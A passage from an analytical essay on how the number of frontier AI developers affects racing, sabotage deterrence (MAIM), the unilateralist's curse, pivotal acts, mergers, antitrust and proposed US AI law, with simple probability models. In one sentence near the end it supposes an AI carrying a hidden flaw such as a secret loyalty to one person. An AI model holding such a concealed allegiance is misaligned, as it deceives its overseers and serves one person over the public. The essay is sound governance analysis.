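Adding players changes who shoots at whom. With four players of fairly similar skill, each shoots at the player just below, except the weakest, who shoots at the strongest. The strongest is still the least likely to win, even though only one player aims at it. With accuracies of 100, 90, 80 and 70 percent, the players' chances of winning are 18, 21, 27 and 34 percent respectively. Archetti expects the same pattern with more players, provided their skills don't differ too much.

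Archetti notes that Kilgour and Brams, among others, have applied the truel to politics, where it is relevant to elections with several parties. It fits AI developers less well because countries and companies don't usually need to eliminate every rival, and they can make deals. Attacking a strong rival may also be more dangerous than attacking a weak one. Archetti tests this by letting the target shoot back, and the strongest player's chance of winning in the first example falls further, to 19 percent.

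A weak rival might also prefer to stay out of the fight. In a three-player duel with a fixed shooting order, the weakest player can sometimes do best by missing on purpose and letting the other two fight. Dorraki, Allison and Abbott (2019) study several such strategies in *Truels and strategies for survival*. So a leader with many rivals may face active opposition from only some of them. But it can't rely on this, because a rival that expects to be the next target has a strong reason to join in.

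### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that this tendency could produce stability. They expect that if one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. A state that expects this has little reason to try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

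One rival that is willing and able to sabotage the leader's project is enough to stop it, so more rivals should strengthen the deterrent. If each rival has an independent 50 percent chance of being able to stop the project, the chance that at least one can is 75 percent with two rivals, 94 percent with four and nearly 100 percent with nineteen. But more rivals also make mistakes more likely. If each has an independent 5 percent chance of mistaking a harmless project for a bid for dominance and attacking it, the chance of an attack is 10 percent with two rivals, 19 percent with four and 62 percent with nineteen.

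The relevant number here is how many states are capable of sabotage, which can be more than are near the frontier. Hendrycks and Khoja mention Russia, which would take no comfort from American promises to use superintelligence peacefully. They think a country with a weak AI programme might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models.

Debate about the proposal has mostly concerned two states. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) deals with the United States and China and leaves third parties aside. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney assume that the United States leads and China threatens to respond. Several of their objections would change if more states were involved.

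One objection is that AI has no clear red line, an agreed point at which rivals will respond. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and a state can always take one more. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing the line at a large fleet of AIs designing the next generation of AI without human help. With many states, each may draw the line in a different place, and sabotage starts when a developer crosses the most nervous state's line.

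Deterrence also requires states to observe one another's progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this will be harder than the deterrence proposal assumes. Each state has one foreign programme to watch if there are two states, and four if there are five.

Wildeford and Delaney add that a victim may not know who attacked it. With two serious rivals, it can make a good guess. With five, a state can sabotage a project and hope another gets the blame, which makes sabotage safer for the attacker but more dangerous for everyone else. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat works even if nobody can identify the saboteur, because its purpose is to stop the project, not to punish anyone. That is a good answer to the claim that deterrence would fail, but it doesn't address the risk that the victim will retaliate against the wrong state.

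Another problem is that sabotage may only cause delay. MIRI reports that in tabletop exercises (games in which people act out a crisis), the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both down but never stopped either. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also finds it implausible that deterrence would halt progress permanently. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) points out that a state that stops its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well keep going and risk sabotage.

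Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might race anyway, but say the threat of sabotage would still slow it down by forcing it to devote resources to protection. More states capable of sabotage would probably add to that delay. If the aim is to buy time, the critics' point about delay is a weaker objection.

Nuclear weapons give states a different kind of deterrent, because a country that survives a first strike can retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formula for when a first strike pays. Let π be the chance that the strike disarms the other side completely, and D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't. Leaving aside the cost of the strike itself, the prize must be worth more than

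D(1 − π)/π.

The formula is for one opponent, but we can extend it to several by letting π be the chance of disarming all of them. If the chance is 90 percent for each and any survivor can do the full damage, the prize must be worth 23 percent of D to justify a first strike against two opponents, 52 percent against four and 6.4 times D against nineteen. More armed rivals therefore make a first strike much less attractive.

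*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that this protection disappears in a race to build AI that matches or exceeds people at everything, because the winner would dominate the others so completely that nobody could strike back. Wildeford and Delaney doubt this, since a country could probably protect its nuclear weapons well enough to keep a credible threat. Rodriguez, summarising a podcast discussion, similarly reports that AI may improve a country's chances of a successful first strike, but that near-certainty is very hard to reach, partly because nobody can rehearse one on the real target. Even a 95 percent chance of success would leave a serious risk of nuclear war.

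Some researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, prefer to make a rival's lead less frightening. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend building resilience so that a state could withstand a rival's advantage for a while. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint. When there are many rivals, resilience has the advantage that a state can prepare without knowing which one will get ahead.

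### When anyone can act alone

If several developers could each carry out a decisive act, and each decides alone whether to do so, the act is likely to happen too often, even if all of them mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this tendency the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

In one example, twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen judge that this would do more harm than good. The twentieth disagrees and releases them, so the most optimistic country's judgment determines the outcome for everyone.

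If each of n developers has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a decisive act to be worthwhile, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. This is 14 percent with three developers, 23 percent with five and 64 percent with twenty. The same figures give the chance that at least one developer breaks a halt when each is 95 percent reliable. Bostrom and colleagues treat the two problems as mirror images, because harmful acts happen too often when any one party can act alone and good agreements happen too rarely when any one party can block them.

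The 5 percent figure suits an act that is clearly bad. In the model of Bostrom and colleagues, each party estimates the act's value with a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. If errors follow a normal distribution, a 5 percent chance of a mistake means the true value is about 1.6 standard deviations below zero. For an act only one standard deviation below zero, each developer is wrong 16 percent of the time, and the chance that at least one acts is 40, 58 and 97 percent for the three field sizes.

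These figures assume that every developer can act. At first perhaps only the leader can, and the others get their chance as they reach its level. A runner-up three months behind faces the decision three months later. If nineteen rivals are all within six months of the leader, all twenty developers will have had the chance after six months, unless defences improve in the meantime. The size of the lead therefore determines how long only one developer has to judge correctly, and the number of near-peers determines how many have to after that.

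Developers also won't make fully independent mistakes, because they see much of the same evidence. If they were all right or wrong together, the chance of a mistaken act would stay at 5 percent however many there were. On the other hand, Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone cares only about the common good, but a real developer might also want the power that a decisive act would bring.

### Ways to lift the curse

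Bostrom and colleagues propose that anyone in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. They describe three ways to do this.

Developers could share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, though this is slow and may not lead to agreement. Sharing may also be impossible if the evidence is dangerous or secret.

Developers could also correct for the unilateralist's curse in their own judgment. A developer that is about to act alone should ask why the others decided against it, and conclude that it has probably overestimated the benefits. In one example, both the true values of possible acts and the errors in judging them have a standard deviation of 1. A party deciding alone should act whenever its estimate is above zero. With two parties, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. This works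 without communication, but each party needs a good idea of how many others could act.

The third way is to let the group decide, whether by holding a vote, following existing laws or letting one member choose for everyone. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss the risks together. The moratorium held until a conference produced guidelines in February 1975.

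If developers decide by majority vote, a larger group makes fewer mistakes. If each developer is wrong 5 percent of the time, the majority is wrong 0.7 percent of the time with three developers, 0.1 percent with five and practically never with twenty. A field of twenty is therefore the safest of the three under majority vote, although it is by far the most dangerous when each developer acts alone.

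A vote among AI developers would have its own bias. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to act leaves out anyone who thought the act was a bad idea and so never developed the ability. Companies at the frontier of AI are there partly because they were willing to build it. It is also unclear whether a developer that intends to ignore the result should have a vote. If developers defer to national law, the same problem can reappear between countries, because the most permissive one may allow what all the others forbid.

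The main objection to the proposal is historical. Bostrom and colleagues concede that people who acted alone, against the views of their contemporaries, have often brought progress. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably opposed a leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes this record as a reason to reject the proposal.

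Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that past societies discouraged independent action so strongly that a bias towards it did some good. I would not give either answer more weight if the subject were leaks or new scientific ideas, where society can usually recover from a mistake.

 A decisive act is different, because a mistaken one could be permanent, and a long record of useful rebels says little about it.

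Another objection is that sensible people already allow for their own fallibility. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse is much weaker for such people and shouldn't be thought of as a flaw that affects every group. This agrees with the second remedy, so the dispute is mostly about how often people reason that way. A developer that has spent years racing because it trusts its own judgment more than its rivals' may not.

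### When everyone waits for someone else

More developers can also make a useful act less likely. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a game in which one volunteer can provide something that benefits everyone, but only the volunteer has to give something up. If nobody volunteers, everyone loses. No choice is always best, because a player should volunteer if nobody else will and wait if somebody else will.

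Suppose that the benefit to each developer is worth 1 and that volunteering costs c. A volunteer gets 1 − c for certain. A developer that waits gets 1 unless none of the others volunteers. The two options are equally good when the chance that none of the n − 1 others volunteers is exactly c. If all the developers volunteer with the same probability, the chance that nobody does is therefore

c^(n/(n − 1)).

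If the cost of volunteering is half the benefit, the chance that no developer volunteers is 35 percent with three developers, 42 percent with five and 48 percent with twenty. Each developer volunteers 29 percent of the time when there are three but only 4 percent of the time when there are twenty. *Let George Do It* notes that one volunteer is enough for a group of any size, but a larger group gives each member more reason to leave the job to someone else.

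| Developers (n) | Someone wrongly acts alone | A majority wrongly approves | Nobody volunteers for a useful act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 0.7% | 35% |
| 5 | 23% | 0.1% | 42% |
| 20 | 64% | Practically 0% | 48% |

The chance that nobody acts depends more on how much a volunteer gives up than on the number of developers. If a volunteer gives up the equivalent of a tenth of the benefit, that chance is only 3 percent with three developers and 9 percent with twenty. The number doesn't matter if everyone expects one particular developer to volunteer, because that developer knows the others won't act and so has to do it itself. A leader with a wide margin is an obvious candidate, but when several developers are nearly level, each can hope that another will act.

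Developers face the unilateralist's curse when they disagree about whether a decisive act is good and the one that favours it most can go ahead with little harm to itself. They face the volunteer's dilemma when they agree that the act is good but whoever carries it out will suffer for it, for instance through retaliation.

A decisive act that leaves one developer in control of AI is mostly a case of the unilateralist's curse, because the developer that acts has the most to gain. Sabotaging a reckless project is closer to the volunteer's dilemma, because everyone becomes safer while the saboteur takes the risk. But states may disagree about which projects are reckless, in which case the curse also applies. A large field could therefore be too quick to attack a harmless project and too slow to stop a dangerous one.

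### Whether developers should plan such acts

People who worry about AI risk have argued for years about whether a careful developer should plan a decisive act, which they usually call a "pivotal act". Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, sets out the case for such an act in three steps. Very capable AI could cause human extinction. If the first group to build it safely lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe version. The first group should therefore use its AI to shut the others down by force.

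Critch accepts the first two steps but not the third. Before a developer has AI that powerful, it will probably have other surprising capabilities to show to influential outsiders. They could then help to regulate the technology, so the developer doesn't have to do everything itself at the last minute.

Critch also thinks the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. Rivals that learn of it, perhaps from departing employees, will fear for their property and even their safety, so they will race harder and take more risks. Inside the company, staff will distrust colleagues who seem to have doubts, and once the company has a powerful tool, it will be under pressure to use it before a competitor can respond. Critch wants humanity to have ways of disabling dangerous AI hardware in an emergency, but doesn't want AI developers to be the ones planning to build them.

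One commenter on the essay replies that supporters of pivotal acts are much more pessimistic about persuading global institutions to act, and mostly aren't making a logical mistake. In the commenter's view, telling them that this is the United Nations' job doesn't help if they can't make the United Nations care. "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan," the commenter writes, while agreeing that it is harmful to advocate aggressive action by a single company. Another commenter questions the second step, because a safe leading project might be able to protect people from the other projects without shutting those projects down.

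Critch's second essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, suggests that many people and institutions could change humanity's course through many smaller acts. This takes more coordination but may need less extreme risk-taking. One reader thought Critch's remaining disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent defender of the need for pivotal acts, was about whether any plan that would work is also politically acceptable.

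Having more developers strengthens the case both for and against a decisive act. With nineteen other projects instead of two, at least one is more likely to go wrong, and an agreement among all of them is harder to reach. But a decisive act could also frighten more rivals, and it would have to overcome more of them. If each of twenty developers independently has a 95 percent chance of complying with a halt, the chance that all of them comply is 36 percent. If a decisive act independently has a 95 percent chance of succeeding against each of nineteen rivals, the chance that it succeeds against all of them is 38 percent.

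Someone who thinks agreement among twenty developers is hopeless should be about as pessimistic about a decisive act by one against the other nineteen, unless the act is much more reliable than the developers' promises would be or works through a bottleneck they share. A failed act is also worse than a broken agreement, because a broken agreement returns everyone to the race, while a failed act leaves the leader facing rivals that know what it intended.

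Kokotajlo argued in early work that a modest lead could be enough. He now recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence by being very open with each other about their AI research, according to Lawfare's description of "AI 2040", a plan he wrote with many co-authors. The plan needs the consent of two governments, regardless of how many AI companies their countries have.

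## Reducing the number who must agree

Each extra developer makes a pacing agreement or a halt harder to reach, so it may be easier to reduce the number of parties than to persuade them all. Developers can merge or form alliances, a government can bind all its companies with one law, and one or more governments can replace competing projects with a single project. All of these also change the size of the leader's lead, and some narrow it.

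### Which developers merge

Suppose the leader has rivals three, four and ten months behind, so n is 4 with a twelve-month window. If the leader merges with the runner-up, n falls to 3 and the margin widens from three months to at least four, because the closest remaining rival is the developer that was third. If pooling staff and chips makes the joint project faster, the margin grows further.

If the second and third developers merge instead, n also falls to 3, but the margin doesn't widen. The joint project starts no more than three months behind, and it may start closer if each partner has solved problems that the other hasn't.

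The table applies two of the earlier race models to these mergers. The results for the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model are for a race in which everyone knows who is ahead, enmity is 1 and full precautions take a year.

| Who merges | n | Margin (months) | Risk of disaster (Armstrong and colleagues) | Front project's chance of winning (Gan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 | 3 | 75% | 33% |
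| First and second | 3 | 4 | 67% | 45% |
| Second and third, pooling gains nothing | 3 | 3 | 75% | 44% |
| Second and third, pooling gains a month | 3 | 2 | 83% | 43% |
| First, second and third | 2 | 10 | 17% | 68% |

In Gan's contest, it hardly matters to the leader which two developers merge, because any merger removes a contender. In the other model, where only the margin counts, a merger between the second and third developers is useless at best. Someone who wants a safer race therefore has reason to be wary of mergers among the followers, unless the only purpose is to reduce the number of parties negotiating.

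All these figures assume that merging takes no time. If the leader and the runner-up spent two months combining their teams, their margin would be two months, which is less than the leader had alone.

The followers may not want to merge. In Gan's contest, the second and third developers have a combined 51 percent chance of winning the prize as separate companies, but only 35 percent as one. They would have to gain almost nine months from pooling to make up the difference. This is partly because the formula gives each project one independent chance and counts a merged company as one project, though it could run two.

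A merged leader would have more to lose in a catastrophe, because it would own what both companies had already built. If Gan's payoffs include both companies' stakes, an extra month of speed raises the merged leader's expected payoff by 1.7 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for the leader alone.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies at the front in late 2026, are unlikely partners. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames a deep schism between them for the race towards ever more powerful models. Yet OpenAI's head of global policy said in September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*. But an alliance reduces the number who must agree only if its members decide as one, and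 these three still decide separately how fast to develop AI.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

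This kind of merger widens the margin because a follower joins the leading project. If every follower made and kept the same promise, n would fall to 1.

The promise is harder to apply when several developers are nearly level, since OpenAI can reasonably think that it is as close to AGI as anyone. OpenAI also decides for itself which rivals are value-aligned. And if a third developer is close behind, OpenAI joining the leader would hardly widen the leader's margin. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Google third. If OpenAI had joined Anthropic then, Google would have become the runner-up.

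The promise still exists, but its legal force is doubtful. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware required its new for-profit company to adopt the charter as its principles. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a campaign that had opposed the original plan, calls this an important concession. But it says the promise doesn't legally bind the company because it isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation. The attorneys general can still take OpenAI to court if it breaks its agreement with them.

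In April 2026, OpenAI published new principles. Euronews (2026) noted that they don't mention stepping aside for anyone. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. This is a weaker commitment than stepping aside, because OpenAI could collaborate for a while and then go back to competing. Altman didn't say whether the new principles replace the charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in June.

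### Antitrust law

Developers that agree to slow down together may also be breaking the law. Courts judge most agreements between American competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, a test known as the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds as illegal whatever the justification, and the standard example is an agreement to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a joint pause looks very much like such an agreement, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

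For a pause to work, developers need firm commitments, notice of one another's failed tests, inspections and penalties for cheating. All of these are evidence that an agreement exists, which makes the pause easier to challenge in court.

The antitrust risk depends on which version of Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing developers adopt. If public pressure leads each developer to decide for itself, there is no agreement to challenge. A formal pact carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products.

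Safety may not be a good defence even under the rule of reason. An engineering society once argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", the main American antitrust statute. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who can sue even if the federal government doesn't.

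In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, accusing them of agreeing to slow AI, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They based their complaint on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told the companies to stop pretending that antitrust law had to be suspended "so you can form a cartel", according to The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026).

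Other kinds of cooperation restrict output less directly. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several, including testing one another's models, reporting accidents and sharing computing power for safety work. Companies still worry that regulators will object, for instance to the exchange of commercially sensitive information.

Cooperation of this sort leaves n unchanged but may reduce hostility between developers, and Felstead cites Armstrong and colleagues on why that matters. In their model, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 75 to 50 percent when the margin is three months and full precautions take a year. This is a larger reduction than merging the first two developers gives in the table.

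Felstead wants the federal agencies to explain when they would judge a pause by the rule of reason. Congress could remove most of the antitrust problem by requiring developers to stop at specified levels of capability, because developers who stop to obey a law aren't conspiring with each other.

### Nine companies and two governments

A law also changes who has to negotiate. Suppose nine equal companies are in contention, six American and three Chinese. An agreement among them has nine parties and 36 pairs of parties. If the United States binds its six companies by law, four parties remain, the American government and the three Chinese companies. If China does the same, only the two governments have to agree. In the repeated game used to model cartels, the minimum weight that each party must give to the future for the agreement to hold falls from 0.89 with nine parties to 0.50 with two.

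Under a treaty between two governments, all nine companies still have to obey. If each company has a 95 percent chance of keeping a voluntary halt, the chance that all nine keep it is 63 percent. If each government is also 95 percent reliable, the chance that both keep the treaty is 90 percent. But if companies break the law as often as they would have broken a voluntary halt, the chance that everyone complies is 57 percent, which is lower than without the treaty.

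The law doesn't have to improve the companies' behaviour much to be worthwhile. Once each company is about 96 percent reliable, the treaty does as well as the voluntary halt, and at 99 percent the chance of full compliance is 82 percent. A government that can inspect data centres and jail executives should be able to achieve that reliability if it wants to.

A government that benefits when its companies cheat may not want to check them, and the other government would then have to do so itself. So the number of negotiators falls to two, but someone must still inspect all nine companies.

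A treaty between two governments also leaves out every other country. In September 2026 the next country, France, was more than 20 months behind, which is enough time for a short halt but perhaps not for a long one. A company facing a halt at home could also move its researchers abroad or rent computing power there, starting from what it already knows. Any country willing to host it would also have to agree to the halt. If ten countries each have a 5 percent chance of offering a refuge, the chance that at least one does is 40 percent.

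The effect on the lead depends on whether both governments act. If an American law slows all six American companies equally, their order stays the same, but their lead over China shrinks. If the leading American company is four months ahead of the best Chinese company and the law cuts American speed by a quarter, the Chinese company catches up in 16 months unless China slows down too.

### Amodei's proposals for a law

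On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them:

1. Companies must assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally, and must disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations must test frontier models. The government can block a release, or even training and internal use, through a defined administrative process.
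3. Every frontier company must admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit must prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement.
5. The law should moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei argues for a law on the grounds that "the defection of one company" is enough to put the public at risk, even if Anthropic and most of its competitors are completely safe. The voluntary accords of 2026 can't solve this, because a company can decline to sign.

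For the fourth principle, Amodei suggests a waiting period before a much stronger model can help to build its successors. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, give its length as 60 to 90 days. Anthropic already makes each new model wait 14 days before it works on such research. The company is therefore asking for a legal wait at least four times as long as the one it accepts alone, which is what we would expect from a developer that fears losing its lead. (It has also delayed training its next model from November to January, to improve security and alignment.)

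A 90-day wait is almost as long as the 93 days by which Moonshot trailed Anthropic in early December. One wait wouldn't use up the whole lead, because Anthropic's researchers could keep working with older models, but several in a row might if Chinese developers didn't have to wait too. Amodei would therefore combine the law, which would place American developers under one rule, with measures meant to keep China from catching up: stricter export controls on chips, a ban on China's remote use of data centres, better protection for model weights, and action against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one.

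Congress has not passed any of this. VandeHei and Allen point out that there were no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for a slowdown. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but one policy scholar told Stanton he expects Trump to veto any AI regulation they pass.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks charged that Amodei's plan amounts to regulatory capture, the use of regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to control. VandeHei and Allen quote Sacks's argument that risk assessments and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", and that the plan wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

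A fixed compliance cost does weigh more heavily on small developers. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a developer that spends $5 billion pays 1 percent more, while one that spends $100 million pays 50 percent more. A law like this could therefore lower n by driving out small developers, as well as by putting the rest under one rule. But Amodei's requirements are for frontier models, and most small custom models are far from the frontier. Congress could also exempt companies below a certain size, though safety advocates worry about small models that anyone can download and modify.

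In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises a different concern, that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race he wants to slow. Whether a speed limit would protect Anthropic's position depends on how Congress wrote it. Suppose the law sets a ceiling on capability that rises at half the speed of recent progress. The leader has to stay under the ceiling, but a rival three months behind can continue at full speed and catch up in six months. A rival ten months behind catches up in 20. Such a ceiling therefore eliminates the leader's margin and increases the number of developers at the front.

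If the law instead halves every developer's rate of improvement, the leader keeps its advantage for as long as the law lasts. Amodei's fifth principle could mean either version. A leader that wanted to capture its regulator would ask for the version that preserves its lead and resist the other, so we would learn more about Anthropic's motives from the details of a bill than from the principle.

### One project instead of several

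A government could go further than regulation and merge all its developers into one project. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single project with several. It finds the answer very unclear, but concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good.

The best argument for a single project is that it would end the race between Western companies. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, dividing the same resources among fewer firms lowers the risk, which supports this argument. Forethought expects a smaller benefit, because teams inside one project can still compete and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition can also improve safety. Amodei, for example, asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then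 become much more interested in the practice. A single project wouldn't face this pressure, because it wouldn't have to compete for recruits.

Merging the American developers could increase or reduce their lead over China. Pooling all the chips should make the project faster, and a bigger lead would give it more time to slow down later. But bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could cancel the gain, and China might respond by merging its own developers. If the American project gained two months from pooling and the Chinese one gained three, the lead would shrink by a month. A government that had merged its companies to beat China might also find it politically harder to use its lead for a pause.

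A country that steals the leader's weights catches up at once, so a 25 percent chance of theft would reduce a four-month lead to about three months on average. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government, but it would also be a more valuable target. Forethought thinks a single project would probably be better at keeping its weights from small groups than from China, which would try much harder to steal them.

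Forethought's verdict depends on how its researchers weigh the risks. They put the chance of a disaster from misaligned AI below 10 percent, which is lower than many of their colleagues' estimates, and they give great weight to the danger of dictatorship. Someone who thinks racing companies will probably lose control of their AI could accept most of the analysis and still prefer a single project.

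An international project would reduce the number further. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which describes most of its contents as work in progress, examines the idea of governments building AGI together. If the United States and its allies ran such a project without China, two projects would be left, and the margin between them would matter a great deal. If China joined and nobody else was close, there would be no runner-up and no margin. The countries would no longer race to build AGI, but they would have to agree on who controls it.

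### What fewer developers would cost

Forethought worries most about concentrated power. Competing companies have to sell their best models to keep up with one another, so the rest of the world gets access to them. A single project could keep its best models for itself. It would also work closely with the government, and a small group that controlled both could take over the country. The project's designers could add checks and balances, but these are easier to ignore than competitors, and Forethought asks what would make a very powerful project comply with them.

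This is also a difficulty for OpenAI, which promises in its charter both to assist a rival that is close to AGI and not to "unduly concentrate power." If every company assisted the same rival, they would create the kind of project that Forethought fears.

Having fewer developers also means that fewer outsiders can find a project's mistakes. Suppose each rival has an independent 30 percent chance of noticing a hidden flaw in the leader's AI, such as a secret loyalty to one person. The chance that at least one rival notices it is 83 percent with five rivals and 51 percent with two. If there are no rivals, only the project's own staff and inspectors can find it, and they may depend on the project for their jobs or access.

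If there is only one project, its errors also affect everyone. Suppose each project has a 10 percent chance of building AI with a dangerous flaw. If one flawed system is enough for a catastrophe, the risk is 47 percent with six independent projects and 10 percent with one. But if a sound system could contain the flawed ones, a catastrophe would require all six projects to fail, a one-in-a-million chance, while the risk with a single project would still be 10 percent. If all six used the same method and so shared any flaw, the risk would be 10 percent in either case. People who expect the first dangerous system to be unstoppable therefore have a strong reason to want fewer projects, while people who expect other AI systems to be able to stop it have a reason to want more.

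Forethought suggests some compromises. Several companies could continue to compete, but would need a central body's approval to train a significantly more capable model. Alternatively, a central project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share models close to its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. In both cases, one body would decide how fast frontier models improve, while several companies would still have the expertise to notice its mistakes.
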